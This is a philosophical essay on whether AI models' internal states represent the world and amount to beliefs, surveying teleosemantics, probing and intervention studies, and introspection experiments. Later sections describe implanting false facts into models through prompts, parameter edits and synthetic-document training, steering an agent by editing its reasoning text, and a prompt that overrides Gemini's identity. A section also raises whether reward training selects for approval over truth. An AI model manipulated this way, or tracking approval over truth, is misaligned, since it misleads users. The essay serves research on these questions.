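In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which suggests that AI models are all approaching the structure of a single reality. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and record how similar each model's internal states are for every pair of inputs. If both models treat a dog as more like a wolf than a teapot, and agree in this way across many pairs, their states are "aligned". Huh and colleagues found that larger and better models are more closely aligned, even when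 some learn from text and others from images.

Landau and Keren reply that alignment cannot determine what any of these states is about. If two models each have a state that occurs with dogs and also with badly lit horses, the states match perfectly whether they mean "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". They also note that Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that chance correlations multiply as models grow, and that much of the alignment disappeared after correcting for this.

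Landau and Keren therefore recommend teleosemantics, which asks what a state does for the system that uses it. They favour the version developed by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a state can get its function from learning or design as well as from evolution. A computer program did not evolve by natural selection, but it may have gone through something like learning.

### Two conditions

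Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to language models. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding", such as connecting a word with sensory images, with other words or with a store of facts. Only one, which they call referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but argues that no one has yet explained how a model could have it.

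According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state is about something if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. It has the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training preserved it for doing so.

They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so the world shapes their text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it depend on what others have told them. A model is connected to the world through people in the same way, although it depends on them for everything and we do not.

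"Information" must have a weaker sense here than it did for Dretske, who required a signal to make something certain. Training text includes novels, lies and mistakes, so a sentence in it guarantees very little about the world. If a looser correlation is enough, a model's states carry information about many things at once. The second condition has to determine which one of them a state is about and explain how the state can be wrong.

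A model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and it can succeed or fail at this whatever the world is like. But developers usually train a chatbot further. In one common method, people rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers use its scores as rewards to train the first. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that internal states which help to produce true answers survive this process because of the information they carry. If so, these states have the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent the world when the model gives a false answer.

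More tentatively, they think that prediction alone may sometimes be enough to give a system the right links to the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising the text. This is most plausible where strict rules govern what comes next, as in records of a board game, and some experiments on models' internal states support it.

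### Whether training counts as selection

Natural selection works on a population, some of whose members survive and reproduce, while training usually adjusts a single model in small steps. This difference doesn't seem important, because rewards changed what a brain state did in Dretske's rat without a population of rats. In both cases a state has its present effects because of what it did earlier.

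It is harder to say what training selects for. Suppose that people approve 100 of a model's answers about uranium, but 10 of them are false and people wrongly believe them. Training strengthens the states that produced all 100 answers, including the false ones, so the function of those states may be to track what people will approve rather than what is true about uranium. If so, the states performed their function even when they produced the 10 false answers.

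A defender could reply, as Millikan might, that approval depends on truth, since people who check their facts would stop approving if the answers stopped being true. But this reply relies on the intentions of the people who rank the answers, and Fodor made the same complaint about relying on the intentions of the frog's keeper. The case of the frog's ancestors is different because flies fed them whether or not anyone intended it.

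Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific theories. But the choice of content makes a practical difference in this case, because a model whose states track approval would behave differently from one whose states track truth whenever people were likely to approve of something false.

The dependence on people might also suggest that a model's states have only derived intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that this confuses how a state got its meaning with whether the meaning is its own. A child's thoughts about uranium depend on teachers, but they are still about uranium when the teachers are absent. Likewise, if training has given a model's state a function, the state keeps that function even if nobody ever reads the model's output.

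Coelho Mollo and Millière returned to the subject in a blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, where a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from an ordinary automatic controller. Engineers adjust such a device until it works well, and in both cases people decide what counts as success. The two conditions are weak enough that a heating controller might meet them too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they do not think a system needs a mind, or any understanding, to have states with content. One difference is that the engineer decides which part of the controller stands for temperature, whereas nobody decides which states of a language model will stand for what.

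Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has the same consequence for artificial models that Swampman illustrated for people. Suppose a computer fills an untrained model with random parameters that happen to match a trained model's exactly. The two models would give the same answers, but on their account the accidental one would represent nothing until it had some training of its own. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its parameters result from the original's training. So nobody could tell from the parameters alone whether a model's states were about anything.

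### Text, pictures and actions

The two conditions give different results for different kinds of system. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, they are roughly as follows.

| System | Link to things in the world | Selection for tracking those things |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only to predict text | Indirect, through writers | Perhaps, in narrow areas such as board games |
| Learns from text, then from rewards for accuracy | Indirect, through writers | Yes |
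| Learns to match pictures with captions | Through photographs and writers | Unlikely |
| Language model that gives a robot instructions, with no further training | The same as before | Nothing new |
| Learns to act on what it sees | Through its own cameras and joints | Plausibly yes |

The third row is surprising because photographs seem to connect a model with the world much more directly than sentences do. What a photo shows depends on what was in front of the camera, whatever the photographer believed. But this more direct link helps only with the first condition. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It succeeded in training if it matched a picture with the caption it came with, even if that caption was false. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider it a worse candidate than a text-only chatbot whose training rewarded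 accuracy. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that accepts pictures as input and learns from rewards for describing them accurately would meet both conditions.

Putnam describes entry rules, which take a speaker from experiences to words, and exit rules, which take a speaker from decisions put into words to actions. A text-only chatbot has neither, however much its training rewards accuracy. A model that describes photographs has something like entry rules, if a camera's signals can stand in for experience, but it has no exit rules.

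Giving a language model a body does not necessarily change what its states are about. In SayCan, a robotic system from 2022, a language model breaks a spoken request into simple steps, and separate software makes the robot carry them out. The robot's successes and failures do not change the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Searle also thought that attaching motors to a program would not give its symbols meaning, but he thought that no further causal links would help, whereas on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account training could.

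RT-2, a later system, starts from a model trained on text and images, which its developers then train to control a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière's post also mentions two more recent examples, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from a mixture of images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states persist in such models because they help to choose actions that bring about a certain result.

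How closely a robot's internal states are linked to the world depends on its training. A model that learns by copying recorded movements is in much the same position as one that learns by predicting text. The recorded movements may have been successful, but the model is rewarded for matching them. If training instead strengthens whatever states led the robot to pick up a cup, those states depend on where the cup really was. People may have chosen the task, but whether the robot picked up the cup doesn't depend on what they believe. This avoids the problem with training on human approval, at least when a sensor rather than a person detects the result.

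Such a robot would have both entry and exit rules and would come closer to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's requirement. They describe a slight intention as a connection that leads from an internal representation to behaviour, and the robot seems to have one if its state representing the cup makes its arm reach. Searle would still deny that the robot understands anything. The robot would also have learned only about things like cups, and its word "Peano" would depend on other people's writing as much as before.

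A system can learn from results without having a body. For example, training can reward a model for writing computer programs that run and give the right output. Success then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program, though it concerns only what happens inside a computer. Many current systems also combine language models with search, stored notes and the ability to run code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content would belong to the model, a planning component, or the whole system while it is working. They also suspect that a model's states may divide up the world in ways that match no human concept, because its training rewards different things from those that mattered to our ancestors. A state that regularly occurs when a model writes about uranium might then be about something we have no word for.

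## Whether artificial systems' inner states play the right part in behaviour

A state that regularly occurs when a model writes about uranium might make no difference to what the model writes. On Lewis and Armstrong's view, an artificial system has no beliefs if nothing inside it affects its behaviour the way beliefs affect people's behaviour, however well its internal states are linked to the world.

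### Two sources of the same sentence

Suppose a chatbot helping someone plan a trip outputs "I believe the museum is closed on Mondays." The sentence might come from a state that also leads the chatbot to schedule the museum for Tuesday and leave Monday free for the harbour. But the chatbot might instead be producing a common phrase, with no such state affecting the rest of the plan, and the sentence alone does not show which is the case.

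People find it hard to keep the second possibility in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike text, much as people see faces in clouds. Until recently, only people could keep up a varied and sensible conversation, so conversation was good evidence of thought. It is weaker evidence when the speaker is a language model, because the model learned from text in which people constantly talk about their beliefs.

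A model could have beliefs even though the first stage of its training rewards predicting text, because that training leaves open how the model makes its predictions. It might predict the sentence about Mondays using a state that plays the role of a belief. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it does.

### Reading a state and changing it

A language model's activations are the vectors it calculates as it processes text. In probing, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to work out some fact from the activations, such as whether the text describes a museum as open. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about that fact. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output.

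Lewis's example of a "power on" light shows why probing cannot establish a causal role. Anyone can tell from the light whether the motor is running, but unscrewing the bulb does not stop the motor. Similarly, a successful probe may have found a state that carries information the rest of the model does not use. Intervening on the state, like unscrewing the bulb, tests whether it affects the output. If the output changes as it would with a change of belief, the state has at least one of a belief's effects.

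In 2022, researchers intervened in this way on a model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Changing the model's internal representation of the board affected its moves, as Freire and colleagues recount. Later studies have tried the same with models that reason in ordinary language, with less clear results.

### An agent that walks into walls

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent in a small text maze. The agent, run by the language model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 steps, it received a drawing of the whole maze, wrote some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down.

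Probes applied to the agent's activations before it began to reason identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with no errors on situations outside their training data. They identified its exact square only 34.8 per cent of the time, but were within one square 95.5 per cent of the time. Yet the agent did not always act on what it could report. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that a wall blocked a certain direction, but the agent still moved that way.

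To measure such mismatches, Okcu and colleagues compared the agent's move with the best move given the probes' estimates. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the key is to the agent's right and 0.2 that it is above. If a move towards the key is worth 1 and any other move 0, moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up 0.2. An agent that moves up has a "belief-action gap" of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. On the study's scale of values, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the probes had become worse at locating the agent. This suggests that reasoning helped the agent use its information but did not make the information more precise. The first figure is not very reliable, because the researchers had to infer what the agent valued from its moves, and before reasoning these inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves, when guessing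 would get 25 per cent.

They then edited the agent's written reasoning, adding a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. When the agent was less than 70 per cent sure of the move it eventually made, the second choice became its first choice every time. When it was at least 95 per cent sure, the second choice still became its first in 62.5 per cent of cases. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6 per cent of the time.

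Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers added a pattern associated with a particular move to activations from which they could tell how settled the agent's choice was. The agent switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as with a random pattern of the same size. When they replaced all the activations at one layer, over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, with those from a different decision, the agent switched to that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

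So researchers can read something from a model's activations and still be unable to control the model by changing them. Okcu and colleagues add that the failed edits do not show that the model does not use the information, since other edits might have worked. The edits also targeted the agent's choice of move, not its information about its location, so they do not show whether that information guides its moves.

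### Strengthening one of two answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) found clearer effects in another experiment, reported in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked, "What is the capital of France?" The models reasoned in writing before answering. To measure how strongly each answer figured in this reasoning, the researchers copied activations from the reasoning into a second run of the same model with a neutral prompt, and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York.

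By this measure, New York figured more strongly when the prompt attributed the false statement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* than when it attributed it to an anonymous post on Reddit, which is how a belief should respond to the reliability of its source. The researchers then took activations that encoded the answer a model had not chosen and repeatedly added them while the model was reasoning. Across two tasks and two models, the balance between the answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Adding noise or an unrelated concept had no similar effect.

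This is evidence that the state has a causal role. But an intervention counts as a success even if it makes a model that strongly favoured Paris favour it only slightly less, so the percentages are not comparable with the 3.6 per cent of moves that changed in the maze. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report that the intervention could also reverse the final answer.

They also use "belief" broadly, for any concept that emerges in the activations and guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true. But a state can represent New York without representing it as the capital of France. Someone trying not to mention New York, for example, also has New York in mind. A belief about the capital should also affect where the model would address a letter to the French president, but the experiment measured only the answer to one question.

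### Asking a model about an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, tests whether models can report on a state that researchers have put into them. To get a pattern for "bread", the researchers recorded a model's activations when they asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations when they asked about other words. They then told the model that they could insert "thoughts" into it, inserted such a pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

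The researchers required a model's report to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Accuracy was not enough, because training could have produced a correct sentence such as "I am a language model" without any link to the model's inner workings. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named a concept the researchers had inserted in about 20 per cent of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials where they inserted nothing.

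A second experiment tests more directly what a state does. The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if the researchers inserted the pattern for "bread" into its activations from *before* the forced answer, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. Inserting the pattern afterwards had no similar effect. People normally accept a word as their own if they meant to say it, so the pattern did part of what an intention does. The model also explained why "bread" had come to mind, but this explanation must have been invented, because the researchers had put the pattern there.

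Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen reported an inserted thought in 53.9 per cent of its usable responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Correct guesses became much rarer if the researchers stopped inserting the pattern before the model began its reply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and that the correct guesses come from the inserted pattern pushing the model towards the word.

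Even Qwen's reports of detecting an inserted thought need careful interpretation. With one setting that worked well, Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen also reported, 29 per cent of the time when asked, that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent trials, it answered yes when asked whether Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains. But when Qwen reports a thought about apples, the word it uses usually doesn't depend on which concept the researchers inserted, so this part of the report fails Anthropic's own requirement.

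### Sentences in a memory file

Researchers can also look for beliefs outside the activations, because many artificial agents store information in files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that such agents have beliefs. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent has a "memory stream", a file of English sentences recording what it has observed. A program selects the relevant sentences and passes them to a language model, which writes a plan for the agent to follow. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their answers in its plans.

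The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an agent observes that something is so, the program adds a sentence to that effect to its memory stream. Together with the agent's goals, the sentence leads to actions that would tend to achieve those goals if the sentence were true.
2. On most theories, a state with causes and effects like these is a belief.
3. So the agents have beliefs.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the second premise one theory at a time. The agents satisfy Stalnaker's definition of belief, which depends only on what a believer is disposed to do. They also satisfy Fodor's requirement that beliefs be inner representations with content and causal powers, since their language of thought is English. The stored sentences fit Lewis's Ramsey sentence because the agents' designers made the files work as common-sense psychology describes. The agents might not count as believers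 under theories that take the role of belief from the science of the human mind, and they would be borderline cases at best if belief also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences.

This argument is easier to test by intervention than arguments from studies of activations. If the memory stream contains "The party has moved to the park", anyone can delete the sentence and see whether the agent still goes to the park. In the maze experiment, adding one sentence could change an agent's move, which supports the claim that text can steer such systems. But that sentence told the agent which move was correct, so it worked more like advice than like a belief about the maze.

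The second premise is fairly easy to satisfy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple learning program could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goal. Anyone who finds this absurd will count it against the theory. They also appeal to Davidson's view that believers are those whose behaviour we can interpret as rational, but Davidson also required a suitable causal history, as his verdict on Swampman shows. Another worry is that the language model that reads the file receives a character's backstory, goals and memories, and may simply be writing what that character would do next.

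### Playing a part

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take this worry seriously, although they define belief broadly. They say a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. They think language models are often harder to predict this way than animals, for several reasons.

One difficulty is that we have to know what a system wants before its actions can reveal what it believes. A dog that scratches at a cupboard probably wants food, and so probably believes there is food inside. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, so the same output fits many combinations of belief and desire. Another difficulty is that a chatbot's only actions are utterances. If a man says the ice is safe but walks round the lake, his walk shows what he thinks. A chatbot that contradicts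 itself gives us no other actions to go by, so it is not obvious which statement reflects what it believes.

A model's apparent beliefs also change with the prompt. In one test, a prompt told Google's model Gemini that it was a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House and that the president had come to inspect. Gemini replied that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. In such scenarios, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. But when a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to get any other answer from it. When told only to *pretend* to be Qwen, it went back to being Gemini as soon as the researchers told it to stop.

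Smith and colleagues infer that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself. They reject the possibility that Gemini was only following instructions, because the instruction to pretend did not have the same effect. But an obedient model might also behave this way, because "You can stop role-playing now" cancels an instruction to pretend but not a statement presented as fact. So the experiment shows that Gemini treats the two prompts differently, but it doesn't settle whether Gemini believes either.

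It is normal for a belief to change with what someone is told, as when people believe that a museum is closed because a notice says so. But it is odd that a single sentence in a prompt can replace something as well established as a system's own identity, and that the change disappears with the prompt. Someone who thinks language models have beliefs can accept this and say that those beliefs last only for one conversation. It is then hard to distinguish such a short-lived belief from a role that the model plays consistently until the conversation ends.

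### Telling a belief from a display

A belief has effects even when nobody asks about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this idea to test whether models believe false claims that researchers have given them, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They gave each claim to a Llama model by putting a persuasive account in the prompt, editing the parameters linked to the claim, or training the model on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the claim as true.

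They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They also told it that it had been trained on something false and should answer with what it "actually" believed. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. The edited models did badly on all of these tests. Models that had the fact only in their prompt used it in their work but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents usually used the fact and kept to it when challenged, and probing showed that they represented it much as they represented true facts.

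Passing only some of these tests might mean very little. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way of training models to act on facts in a prompt, and counts a response as a failure if it cites the prompt as its source. This rules out an obvious sign that a model is only displaying a belief, such as the phrase "according to the facts provided". But a model could learn to drop the phrase and still treat the fact as part of a script. That is a reason to apply the tests of Slocum and colleagues as well, as this study does.

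Consistency across many questions is better evidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's outputs, predicts its responses to new prompts. For example, if a model's forecasts imply a 70 per cent chance of rain, its advice about picnics and umbrellas should fit that figure. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs in this sense. However, successful prediction cannot exclude role-play, because a good actor's lines are also consistent.

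The causal-role theory suggests a stricter test that combines these methods. Slocum and colleagues measured many effects but only read the model's activations, while Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues changed activations but measured few effects. In the combined test, researchers would find a state that seems to represent cakes as baking at 450°F, then weaken it without changing the prompt. If the oven code, the budget and the model's answers all moved back towards 350°F, and the state had survived an instruction to stop role-playing, that would be good evidence of a stable belief. If the model still recommended 450°F in conversation while a different state kept the oven code at 350°F, the model would only be displaying the belief in conversation.

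Some results may not fall clearly on either side. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. People can be inconsistent in a similar way, like the man in Peacocke's example who has sexist habits but sincere non-sexist thoughts. Lewis required a state to fit most common-sense claims about belief, not all of them, and he gave no rule for how close the fit must be.
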